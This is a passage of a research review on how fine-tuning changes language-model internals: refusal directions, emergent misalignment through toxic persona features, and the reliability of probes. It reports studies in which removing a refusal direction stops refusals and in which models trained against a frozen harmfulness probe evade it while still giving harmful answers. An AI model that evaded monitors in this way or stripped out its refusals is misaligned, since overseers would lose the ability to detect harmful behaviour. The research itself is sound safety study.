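The base model's direction works about as well in the Instruct model as the Instruct model's own direction, for both reading and steering. Results were similar for Mistral-7B. Because steering is an intervention, this test is strong evidence that the fine-tuned model still uses the base model's direction.

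Even so, the base probe's accuracy on cities rose from 81 per cent in the base model to 96 per cent in the Instruct model. Fine-tuning may have pushed true and false statements further apart along the probe's direction, or it may only have shifted all the scores relative to the probe's fixed cut-off.

### Refusal

Refusal is the strongest case for change in this study. Removing the Instruct model's own refusal direction almost eliminated its refusals of harmful prompts, while removing the base model's direction had little effect. The SFT model is a less convincing example because it still refused most harmful prompts without its own refusal direction. No single direction accounts for most of its refusals, so it isn't surprising that removing the base model's direction didn't stop them either.

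A further comparison suggests that the two fine-tuned models share something the base model lacks, even though they came from separate fine-tuning runs on different data. Removing the SFT model's refusal direction from the Instruct model cut refusals from 98 to 36 per cent, and adding it on harmless prompts raised them from 0 to 98 per cent.

Both runs may have built similar representations or strengthened a direction that was already in the base model. Transfer from the chat model to the base model favours the second explanation. Du and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kissane and colleagues, which found that base models already refuse some harmful requests and that a chat model's refusal direction also works in its base model. If adding this direction makes the base model refuse, the base model's later layers can already turn it into a refusal. Fine-tuning would then mainly have strengthened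 the link between harmful requests and the direction.

This reply has limits. A vector added close to the output could work just by raising the probability of words such as "sorry", which would be little evidence about earlier layers. The pre-training text of recent base models also probably contains many chatbot refusals, so their ability to refuse may come from imitating fine-tuned models.

What the refusal direction represents is also unclear. Arditi and colleagues, who introduced it, named it for its effect on behaviour and acknowledge that it could represent "harm" or "danger" instead. They showed that its effect is fairly specific. When they edited the weights to stop models from writing to the direction, the scores of the largest model in each of five families changed by at most 1.5 points on three tests of general ability. Fine-tuning can therefore make refusal depend on a small part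 of the activation space, whether or not that part is new.

### How the training method affects refusal

If fine-tuning only strengthened a mechanism that the base model already had, we might expect different training methods to produce much the same mechanism. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests in three ways: ordinary SFT, SFT on answers that first reason about whether a request is safe, and ORPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, as DPO does.

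In all three models, each method shifted the refusal direction away from the base model's and from those the other methods produced. The directions from SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the one from reasoning-based training. In Llama and Qwen, the size of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts also peaked in the middle-to-late layers after SFT and ORPO, but rose gradually through the network after reasoning-based training.

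The researchers argue that training on reasoning creates a distinct way of computing refusal. A simpler explanation is that, at the end of a harmful prompt, an ordinary SFT model is about to refuse, while a reasoning-trained model is about to start reasoning. If the researchers measured activations there, as Arditi and colleagues did, the coming refusal would be less visible in the reasoning-trained model even if both models eventually used the same mechanism. Measuring the reasoning-trained model again just before it gives its decision would help settle this.

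Nguyen and colleagues also patched individual attention heads and MLP blocks to see which ones affected refusal. In Llama, one head in layer 30 suppressed refusal after all three kinds of training, with effects of −0.33 after SFT, −0.20 after reasoning-based training and −0.15 after ORPO. The largest effect after reasoning-based training came from the MLP block in layer 31, at +0.90. In Qwen, MLP blocks had the largest effects after every method, though the one in layer 31 suppressed refusal after reasoning-based training. So which components affect refusal most seems to depend on the training method, but at least one component in Llama has the same role after all three.

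It is hard to say how much of this comes from the training method. The SFT models trained on 20,000 prompts and the ORPO models on 11,179. The models also differed in how often they refused. On one set of attacks, the Llama models gave harmful answers 34 per cent of the time after SFT, 7 per cent after reasoning-based training and 1 per cent after ORPO. The study does not compare repeated training runs of the same method. When the researchers resampled the prompts, the ranking of Gemma's components was unstable after SFT and ORPO.

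In this study, the refusal direction and the components behind it both vary, which is evidence that fine-tuning changes how models encode and use information. That variation is hard to reconcile with the view that safety training always switches on one fixed mechanism. The study doesn't show that the models gained any information about harm. Patching even the first layer affected refusal in nearly all the fine-tuned models, and the researchers take this as a sign that concepts of harm come from pre-training.

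### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour far outside the subject of its data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that the effect appeared in 20 per cent of answers to eight selected questions but only 6 per cent on a broader set of 48.

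When Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, most of the misalignment disappeared, which suggests that the model was responding to the apparent intent behind the code. Nadaf's experiments on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct did not replicate this result. Training on the insecure code produced misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent for the educational version.

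Emergent misalignment is a useful test because nobody trained the model on the broader harmful behaviour. The narrow data either created a general tendency to cause harm or activated one that was already there.

### A return to the base model?

Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, argues that instruction tuning had suppressed harmful behaviour already present in the pre-trained model, and that training on insecure code wore that suppression away. He compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the pre-trained model, the Instruct model made from it, and the Instruct model after further training on insecure code.

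At each layer, Giordani took the difference between the first two models' average activations on insecure code and called it the alignment direction. He then measured how far each model's activations lay along it. The insecure-code model was close to the Instruct model in the early layers but moved back towards the pre-trained model in deeper layers.

That result is consistent with erosion but is weak evidence for it, because the measure only tracks movement along the line from the pre-trained model to the Instruct model. Any loss along that line looks like a return to the pre-trained model, and the measure would miss a new representation perpendicular to it. The line also includes everything that instruction tuning changed, such as how to hold a conversation. Comparing the full distances between the three models' activations would show whether the insecure-code model moved closer to the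 pre-trained one.

Drift in activations may be a poor sign of misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that activations drifted back and forth throughout training, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

To explain why the effect spreads, Giordani compared how instruction tuning had changed activations on insecure code and on toxic conversations. In the last layer, the second main direction of change for code was very similar to the first for toxic text, so weakening this shared direction could affect both. But the comparison included only the pre-trained and Instruct models, so it doesn't show that training on insecure code weakened the direction.

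A better test starts from a model that never had safety training. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had learned to answer every request. Before fine-tuning, it scored 7 per cent for misalignment, and the problems were confined to a few narrow areas. After training on incorrect advice, it became broadly misaligned, about as much as the safety-trained version did. Losing safety training therefore can't fully explain the misalignment, though fine-tuning could still have eroded the model's more general training as an assistant.

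### Personas that existed before the fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues propose a different kind of reuse. During pre-training, a model learns to imitate many kinds of speaker, including malicious ones. Because imitating a malicious speaker makes bad advice more likely, fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens that persona, which then affects answers on every subject.

To look for these personas, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations for pre-training text. They compared the features' average strength before and after fine-tuning, then steered the model with the 1,000 that had increased most. The feature with the strongest effect was active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on role-play jailbreaks. Adding this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned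 models. The feature was also more active in every misaligned model they examined than in the aligned ones.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found that only 7 to 27 per cent of features shifted at all in four fine-tuned models, and that features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became stronger in all four.

These results show that fine-tuning can produce broad misalignment by changing how strongly a model uses existing features. They provide less evidence about whether fine-tuning also builds new features, because a dictionary learned from pre-training text would probably miss them.

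Nadaf tested the persona account more directly, by identifying the relevant directions before any harmful fine-tuning. He gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same answer twice, once after a system prompt describing a reckless speaker and once after a prompt describing a careful one. Because the answer's tokens were identical, the difference in activations reflected who the model had been told was speaking. In each of four subject areas, Nadaf summarised these differences as a four-dimensional subspace. The subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on average, where 1 is complete overlap and random subspaces would score about 0.0008.

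He then fine-tuned the model on harmful advice while removing this persona subspace from its activations. The model gave misaligned answers 0 per cent of the time, compared with 27.7 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning and 27.5 per cent when he removed a random subspace of the same size. Adding the persona subspace to the original model, without fine-tuning, made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned.

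The second result is good evidence that the original model could already turn these directions into broad misalignment. The first result is harder to interpret, because the model also stopped giving the harmful advice it was being trained on (its score for doing so fell from 0.90 to 0). The intervention may have kept the model from learning to give any bad advice, which would leave nothing to spread to other subjects.

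Removing the subspace after fine-tuning eliminated only 36 per cent of the misalignment. Nadaf's experiment can't show whether the rest depends on other directions, some of which fine-tuning could have built, or whether the intervention works less well at that stage. The persona directions existed before the harmful fine-tuning, but Nadaf started from an Instruct model, so they may have come from earlier fine-tuning rather than pre-training.

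Fine-tuning can also produce the same behaviour through different features when the usual ones are blocked. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) discouraged models from strengthening a fixed set of features during fine-tuning and cut emergent misalignment by up to 95 per cent, without reducing performance on the training task. With longer training, misalignment returned, apparently through other features or layers. Strengthening the usual features is therefore probably the easiest way for a model to become misaligned, but not the only way.

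### Do separate fine-tunes use the same attention heads?

If narrow fine-tuning activates something that already exists, separate fine-tuning runs from the same model should change the model in similar ways. Nadaf compared three models that other researchers had fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. The shifts in their activations had a similarity score of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for the shifts produced by matched random changes to the weights. Soligo and colleagues (2025) had earlier found similar misalignment directions in separately fine-tuned models, and had used a direction from one model to reduce misalignment in another.

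Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, tested whether emergently misaligned models also share the attention heads behind the behaviour. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the same three kinds of advice. For each model, they took the difference between its average activations on misaligned and aligned answers to 50 prompts as the misalignment direction. They copied each head's output from the fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this moved the activation at layer 23 towards that direction.

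Three of the 368 attention heads tested in each model were among the top five in all three models. To see whether the top heads affected behaviour, the researchers replaced those heads' outputs with the original model's while the fine-tuned model was generating its answers.

| Share of answers that were misaligned | Medical | Financial | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
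| Top five heads replaced | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Random heads from the same layers replaced | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

Replacing the top five heads greatly reduced misalignment in the financial and sports models and had a smaller effect in the medical one, without making the answers less coherent. The researchers also swapped the outputs of the three shared heads between fine-tuned models. On average, the swapped outputs restored 59 to 119 per cent of the heads' original effect on how strongly the model preferred misaligned answers.

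The shared heads therefore help cause the behaviour, and their outputs are partly interchangeable. The evidence is limited, since these tests used only nine prompts and the misalignment directions came from answers that the medical model had written. All three runs also used the same random seed, which may have steered them towards similar changes because LoRA starts from a random matrix. Replacing a head's output also removes any changes that reached it from earlier layers, so fine-tuning may have altered those layers more than the head itself.

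The overlap also doesn't show whether the heads had their function before fine-tuning. They could already have carried information about reckless speakers in the original model, or the similar training data could have given them the same new function three times. One way to check is to give the original model Nadaf's reckless system prompt. If the model then gives bad advice, and disabling the three heads makes it stop, fine-tuning probably reused something the heads were already doing.

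## Whether a change in probe accuracy means a change in what is encoded

Those who think fine-tuning reuses existing representations and those who think it changes them both rely heavily on probes. Sceptics object that a probe's accuracy depends not only on what the model represents, but also on what the probe itself can learn, which activations it receives, and whether simple cues in the text match the labels. Fine-tuning can affect all of these, so a probe's accuracy may change even if the model represents the property just as well as before.

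### When the probe learns the task itself

If activations preserve everything in the input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them, as Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They proposed a way to measure this, using the task of labelling each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it for every occurrence, so "cat" might always count as a verb. A probe can get these labels right only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

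selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a language model that predates BERT.

| Probe | Layer | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 1 | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
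| Linear | 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The large neural network is only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real task, but it can memorise most of the random labels. Its high accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech.

Hewitt and Liang's linear probe is slightly less accurate on layer 2 than on layer 1, yet more selective. They suggest that layer 1 may score higher because individual words are easier to identify there, which helps the probe memorise. Similarly, if fine-tuning made words easier to identify, a grammar probe could become more accurate even if the model represented grammar no better. Running the control task on both the base and fine-tuned models would help detect this, because accuracy on the random labels should rise too.

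*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for not resembling natural language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same label, so the best solution is a lookup table. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its probe scored 74.5 per cent on random labels, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones, which would make it the least selective probe in the study. Other tests in the study had suggested the opposite, so the paper questions whether control accuracy comes from the probe alone. This criticism seems fair, because the probe can memorise a word's label only if the activations show which word it is.

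A control is most useful when it targets a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Activations from earlier in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One of the study's controls shuffles the labels among activations at the same position, which leaves only the positional cue. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

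Hewitt and Liang's control task, which gives each word a random label, doesn't work for labels on whole prompts, such as "harmful". A probe can memorise the random word labels and reuse them at test time because the same words appear in the training and test sets. Prompts normally don't recur, so a probe trained on random prompt labels would score at chance on new prompts, however powerful it was.

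### Measuring how hard the labels are to extract

Minimum-description-length (MDL) probing measures how hard it is to extract a property, as well as how accurately a probe predicts it. Voita and Titov proposed it in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). Suppose two people have the activations for the same 1,000 sentences, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other. With two possible labels, sending them directly takes 1,000 bits. If a probe can predict the labels from the activations, the message can be shorter.

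In one version of the method, the sender transmits the first 100 labels directly, at a cost of 100 bits. Both people then train the same probe on those 100 examples and use its predictions to encode the next batch. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so confident correct predictions are cheap. They retrain the probe after each batch. If the next 400 labels cost 0.5 bits each and the last 500 cost 0.2, the whole message takes 100 + 200 + 100 = 400 bits. For N labels of K kinds, the result is usually given as a compression ratio:

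compression = N log₂ K / total message length

Here the compression ratio is 1,000/400 = 2.5. Suppose that with a second model's activations, the middle batch takes 0.9 bits per label to encode and the last batch still takes 0.2. The two final probes are equally good, but the message takes 560 bits and the compression ratio falls to 1.8. The second model's activations contain the property in a form that takes more examples to learn, and comparing final accuracy would not detect this difference.

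Voita and Titov tested minimum description length (MDL) probing with a neural network probe that Hewitt and Liang had found to have low selectivity. They report that MDL probing gives reliable results without the tuning that selectivity requires.

Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021) applied it before and after fine-tuning in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*. They fine-tuned BERT and two related models, XLNet and ELECTRA, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives compression for the grammatical relations between words.

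| Model | Last layer, before and after | Best layer, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 11.06, 9.76 | 15.25, 13.81 |
| XLNet | 7.26, 3.08 | 14.13, 13.54 |
| ELECTRA | 13.62, 11.98 | 16.15, 15.15 |

Fayyaz and colleagues conclude that XLNet forgets the most linguistic knowledge in its final layers. Its last layer lost more than half its compression, but its best layer lost only 4 per cent. The information was still easy to extract in the middle of the network, so "forgetting" describes only the last layers. A study that probed only the last layer would greatly overstate the model's overall loss.

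MDL probing results still depend on the type of probe. If fine-tuning changed how a property is encoded so that the probe learned it more slowly, compression would fall even if the activations contained as much information about the property as before.

### Word order after training on grammar

Mosbach and colleagues give the clearest warning about fine-tuning. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on several tasks, including CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical, and SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive. They then refitted linear probes at each layer. One probe, called bigram-shift, detected whether two neighbouring words had been swapped.

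A sentence has many activations, so the researchers tried giving the probe either the activation at the special first token (CLS), which the fine-tuned classifier also used, or the average activation over all tokens. The table gives the change in the bigram-shift probe's accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over layers 7 to 12.

| Model | CoLA, first token | CoLA, average of tokens | SST-2, first token | SST-2, average of tokens |
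|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | +4.73 | +1.45 | −4.63 | −3.24 |
| RoBERTa | +5.35 | +1.74 | −7.22 | −4.87 |
| ALBERT | +3.39 | +0.66 | −5.15 | −2.73 |

Before training on CoLA, the models already represented most of the word-order information that a probe later found at the first token, but it was spread across the sentence. Training on CoLA, which requires grammatical knowledge, improved the first-token probe for word order in all three models. But most of the gain disappeared when the probe received the average of the tokens, and first-token accuracy did not rise significantly above what the original models achieved with averaging. The first-token gain alone is therefore not enough to show that training taught the models about word order.

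The first token had probably gathered this information during fine-tuning. The wider spread of its attention in RoBERTa suggested this, although the researchers did not repeat the attention analysis on BERT. RoBERTa showed a similar pattern after fine-tuning on another task, RTE (sentence inference). The accuracy of a probe for swapped clauses rose by 3.27 points at the first token and fell by 0.48 points with averaging.

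Gathering information at one position does change the activation there, probably in a way that helps the classifier, but it doesn't mean that the model learned anything new about word order. Anyone making a claim about what fine-tuning added therefore needs to specify whether they mean one token's activation or the whole sentence.

The drops in probe accuracy after fine-tuning on SST-2 are harder to explain this way, because they remain large with averaging. Mosbach and colleagues also measured how well the fine-tuned models could predict hidden words using the original output layer. Predictions got worse after both kinds of fine-tuning, but more so after SST-2, which suggests a larger change to the activations. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether the models lost the information about word order or now encode it in a way that a linear probe can't read.

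### What a classifier can learn from the words alone

A text-only baseline is a classifier trained on the same labels as the probe but given only the text, usually as word counts. If it does as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy is weak evidence that the model represents anything beyond the words.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) used this test on probes that detect malicious prompts. The probes read the last layer's activation at the last token and were more than 98 per cent accurate on held-out prompts from the datasets used for training. Classifiers that only counted words or short phrases scored 84 to 100 per cent, mostly above 95.

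Similar scores don't prove that the two classifiers use the same cues, so the researchers also changed the prompts. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful words while keeping the sentence structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63 to 92 per cent of these harmless prompts as malicious. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless prompts, the probes correctly classified 83 to 100 per cent of them as harmless. The probes had evidently learned a lot about how malicious prompts in these datasets are phrased. Some of the replacements were odd ("launder money" became "lauder clothes"), which may also have contributed to the probes' errors.

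The probes also did badly on datasets they had not seen, and this was true before and after fine-tuning:

| Model | Familiar data, base and chat versions | New malicious prompts, base and chat versions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.2%, 99.6% | 33.1%, 34.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.6%, 99.5% | 46.7%, 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.6%, 99.6% | 45.7%, 43.4% |

Among the chat models, only Gemma was slightly better on new data, although Wang and colleagues describe the chat models in general this way. The low accuracy may also make the problem look worse than it is. All the prompts in the new dataset were malicious, so accuracy is the share that the probe flagged. If the probe's scores were shifted downwards on all new data, accuracy would collapse even if malicious prompts still scored higher than harmless ones. An AUC comparing new malicious prompts with new harmless ones would show whether this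 had happened.

A probe can fail on new data even when the model can recognise harm. When the researchers asked them whether prompts were safe, the chat models were at least 96.5 per cent accurate on every dataset tested. The probes had learned an easier distinction that worked on their training data.

A text-only classifier scores the same before and after fine-tuning because the text hasn't changed. Word cues therefore can't explain a change in a probe's accuracy on their own. But if a probe can reach 99 per cent on both models by detecting typical phrasing, its accuracy will barely change even if fine-tuning greatly changes how the model represents harm. This is less likely when safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words, as in the XSTest set that Tsatsos used.

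### The same outputs from different activations

Sceptics have a more theoretical reason for caution, which is that a model's behaviour doesn't determine the coordinates of its activations. Lee and Kondor (2026) develop this argument in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*. Let h be a model's final activation and Λ the matrix that turns it into a score for each token. Now transform every final activation with an invertible matrix M and change the output matrix to compensate:

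h* = Mh

Λ* = ΛM⁻¹

Then Λ*h* = Λh, so the new model gives every token the same score as the old one. Lee and Kondor also prove that if two models always give the same scores, their final activations must be related by such a matrix, provided that the activations vary in every direction and the output matrices don't discard any direction. If the output layer has offsets, the activations can also differ by a constant shift.

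Suppose a model's final activation h is +1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones, and its output score is 3h. A second model could subtract 3 from every activation, giving h* = h − 3, and compute its score as 3h* + 9. Its outputs would be identical, but a probe transferred from the first model with its cut-off at 0 would flag nothing, because the activations would be −2 for harmful requests and −4 for harmless ones.

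Lee and Kondor argue that a good type of probe should adapt to any such change of coordinates, meaning that for every probe that works on the first model, another of the same type gives identical scores on the second. They prove that among probes of limited complexity, only polynomials up to a fixed degree meet this condition, and linear probes are the simplest case. Refitting a linear probe can therefore restore its accuracy after a rotation, stretch or shift that would make a transferred probe fail. In practice the accuracy may not fully return, because the usual penalty on large weights depends on the coordinates.

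The argument applies less directly to fine-tuning than to models trained separately. It concerns models with identical outputs, whereas researchers usually study a fine-tuned model because its behaviour has changed. The proof also covers only the final activations. If fine-tuning does not change the output layer, as when LoRA updates only the attention and MLP blocks, identical scores would require identical final activations, because Λ cannot change to compensate for M. But later blocks can adjust to a change of coordinates in earlier layers, so a transferred probe can still fail in those layers for reasons unrelated to what they encode.

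### What a transferred probe's falling score means

If a transferred probe does worse on the fine-tuned model, comparing it with a refitted one narrows down the explanation.

| Transferred probe | Refitted probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AUC unchanged, but it flags fewer examples | AUC unchanged | The scores have shifted past the old cut-off |
| AUC falls | AUC unchanged | The information lies along a different direction |
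| AUC falls | AUC falls | The property is harder for this type of probe to extract at this layer |

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) is an extreme example. The researchers fine-tuned two models that complied with harmful requests, Mistral 7B Instruct and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct with its refusals removed. They rewarded the models for moving the activations of their own answers to the side that a harmfulness probe classified as harmless. They kept the probe frozen in one version of the experiment, and in the others they updated it after each training step or retrained it from scratch.

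The frozen probe soon stopped flagging harmful answers, but the models continued to give them. Activations for harmful and harmless answers had moved in the same direction, so the harmful ones crossed the probe's old cut-off while the two groups remained separable. This is the shift in the table's first row. Linear probes refitted after training had AUCs of 0.87 to 0.90 in all three versions, compared with 0.88 for the original Mistral and 0.89 for the original Llama. The frozen probe's failure therefore did not mean that the models had stopped representing harmfulness.

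Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't reward a model for evading a probe, so shifts this damaging are probably less common. The reported AUCs are the best across all layers and could miss losses at particular layers, although the researchers found only a few later layers where harmfulness became harder to detect. They also report that the updated and retrained probes rotated by up to about 90 degrees. Some of that rotation may be an artefact of fitting, so the angle between two probes fitted separately to the original model would be a useful baseline.

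The refitted probes may also rely partly on specific words. One model learned to answer a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for a "bomb" dish, and a refitted probe scored the word "bomb" highest in that answer. The researchers take this as evidence that the harmful concept is still detectable, but the probe could equally be responding to a word that is common in harmful text. A text-only baseline would help distinguish these explanations.

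A frozen probe is more informative when researchers also test it on something that should not have changed. *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) did this with models trained to believe invented documents. Training Qwen3-14B's chat version directly on such documents also made it more likely to treat unrelated fictional things as real. The trained model gave the Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*, a 53 per cent chance of being real, up from 3 per cent before training. The researchers' alternative, grafting, trains the base model on the documents and adds the resulting weight changes to the chat model.

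The researchers trained a probe on true and false statements in the unmodified chat model, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned models. They checked it on ordinary facts and translations and used it to separate real people, places and things from fictional or made-up ones.

| AUC of the frozen probe | Unmodified | Trained directly | Grafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, ordinary facts | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
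| Qwen3-14B, real or unreal | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, ordinary facts | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, real or unreal | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

The figures for ordinary facts come from prompts without a system prompt. With a plain prompt, the probe scored even higher, at least 0.97 on all four directly trained Qwen models.

In Qwen, the probe became much worse at separating real from unreal things but still recognised most true statements, so a general change of encoding is unlikely to explain the whole drop. The model's own answers had also changed in the same way. A general change may still explain part of the drop, since the score on ordinary facts fell by 0.08. Refitting the probe on statements about real and unreal things would show whether the distinction had become harder to extract or had moved to another direction.

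In the Llama results, the size of the measured change depends heavily on the choice of score. Before direct training, the probe's average estimate that something was real was 28.6 points higher for real things than for made-up ones. After training, this gap fell to 11.1 points. The same gap in the model's own answers fell from 78.0 to 22.6 points. The probe's AUC barely changed, because AUC reflects only the order of the scores.

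A transferred probe's score can also rise for unclear reasons. After Nutter and colleagues used example answers to train the Qwen models further to hide their new behaviour, the probe's AUC for distinguishing real from unreal things rose to 0.91, above the unmodified model's 0.84. This training seems unlikely to have taught the models more about which things exist.

### How researchers can answer the sceptics

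Simple probes can reduce many of these problems. In Hewitt and Liang's study, the linear probe was almost as accurate as the neural network probes and much less able to memorise. But linear probes can miss information in a more complex form. On a task that required comparing information from different tokens, Lee and Kondor's second-degree probes had AUCs 0.17 to 0.20 higher than linear ones. When a linear probe's score falls after fine-tuning, trying a slightly more complex probe on both the original and fine-tuned models can show whether the information has changed form.

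Another common check is to probe a network with random weights. If the probe does nearly as well there, its accuracy depends little on what the model learned in training. Hewitt and Liang cite Zhang and Bowman, who found that reducing the probe's training data helps distinguish trained models from random ones. For fine-tuning, a closer comparison would be the same base model fine-tuned on unrelated data. If the probe's accuracy changes just as much in that model, the change probably isn't specific to the task under study.

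Researchers can also repeat the fine-tuning with several random seeds, as Nutter and colleagues did for one of their directly trained Qwen models. The frozen probe's AUC on ordinary facts was 0.83 to 0.84 in all three runs, compared with 0.98 in the unmodified model, so the drop was not specific to one run.

With these controls, probes can give good evidence about whether information is available and whether its encoding has moved, but they can't show whether the model uses that information. In the experiments that trained models against probes, refitted probes detected harmfulness about equally well in the models that still gave harmful answers and in those that had largely stopped. Amnesic probing tests whether the model uses the information a probe has found by removing it from the activations and checking whether the model's predictions change.

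## Whether the measured changes are the ones that matter for behaviour

The size of a measured change is useful evidence about behaviour only if larger changes tend to affect behaviour more. Researchers can check this by measuring how much each part of a model changed and, separately, how much the model's performance depends on that part.

### Changed layers and important layers

*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* made this comparison on GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B. The researchers fully fine-tuned each model on six datasets, two each for sentiment classification, question answering and English-to-French translation. They measured the KL divergence between attention patterns and the CKA between activations, and used the logit lens to test how well each layer already predicted the right answer. They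 used edge attribution patching to find the parts that the fine-tuned models relied on.

An edge is a connection from one component to a later one. Because the residual stream is a running sum, the input to a head in layer 10 contains a separate contribution from every earlier head and MLP block. Each contribution corresponds to an edge. Activation patching can test an edge by replacing its contribution with the one from a corrupted prompt, such as a review with its emotional words masked. But each test needs another run of the model, and even a small model has thousands of edges.

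Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced a way to estimate all these effects at once. Let L be a score for the output, such as the logit (the score before conversion to a probability) of the right answer minus that of the best wrong one. If e is the vector an edge carries, then

L(e_corrupted) ≈ L(e_clean) + (e_corrupted − e_clean)·∇L

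where ∇L is the gradient, which gives the rate at which L changes as each coordinate of e changes. The last term estimates the effect of patching the edge. The 2026 study averages this over many prompts and drops the sign to get the importance of the edge from component u to component v:

S(u → v) = | mean of ∇L·(a_clean − a_corrupted) |

Here a is the input to v, and its clean and corrupted versions differ only in what u contributes. For example, if a is (2, 1) with the clean contribution and (0.5, 1) with the corrupted one, and the gradient is (0.4, −0.2), then the score is 0.4 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 0 = 0.6. Patching this edge should therefore lower L by about 0.6. For each pair of prompts, the method scores every edge using only two forward passes and one backward pass.

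The estimate assumes that L changes linearly between the clean and corrupted values, which can be badly wrong. For example, a head that puts 99 per cent of its weight on one token hardly responds to a small change in its query, so the gradient is close to zero. But corrupting the query completely could still move all of the head's attention elsewhere. On one task, Syed and colleagues found that their estimates explained only 27 per cent of the variation in the effects measured by real patching. Their method was still better overall than earlier automated methods at recovering previously identified circuits. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes a later version that integrates gradients, instead of using the gradient at one point, to make the circuits more faithful.

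In the fine-tuned models, the 400 highest-scoring edges alone preserved at least 90 per cent of performance. Their importance was concentrated in a few layers, while changes in attention were spread more evenly. On a scale from 0 (a single layer) to 1 (an even spread), importance scored between 0.40 and 0.74, and attention change scored higher. The layers where attention changed most were often not the ones with the most important edges. Activations changed most in roughly the last tenth of the network, where CKA fell to between 0.7 and 0.9.

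The researchers conclude that the size of an internal change is only weakly correlated with its causal importance. They base this on charts of the two quantities across layers and give no correlation coefficient, so it is hard to say how weak the correlation is.

They also checked the estimates with real patching. Corrupting the top 400 edges reduced performance by 79 to 86 per cent, compared with 44 to 67 per cent for 400 random edges. The drop was larger for the top edges in all 12 combinations of model and task, so the scores are informative. But corrupting random edges also reduced performance a lot, so an edge with a low score can still be important.

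Edge attribution patching identifies what the fine-tuned model depends on, whether or not fine-tuning changed it, which helps explain the mismatch between changed and important layers. For example, a layer that recognises emotional words may be essential for classifying reviews but need no adjustment. Finding the changes that matter requires swapping parts between the base and fine-tuned models, as Perlman and colleagues did when they restored RankLLaMA's original attention weights a few layers at a time. In RankLLaMA, the layers with the largest relevant attention changes did tend to be the important ones.

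A second experiment in the 2026 study prevented some of the changes. Fine-tuning on one task usually made a model worse at another, especially when the two shared many important edges. Freezing the shared components and fine-tuning the rest raised performance on the other task by 2 to 84 per cent relative to ordinary fine-tuning. This suggests that changes to those components caused some of the forgetting. However, freezing any large part of a model limits how much it can forget, so freezing the same number of random components would have been a better comparison.

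All of these results come from models of at most 7 billion parameters trained on three conventional language tasks. Training for safety or long reasoning could produce a different relationship between change and importance to behaviour.

### Rotations that leave a probe working

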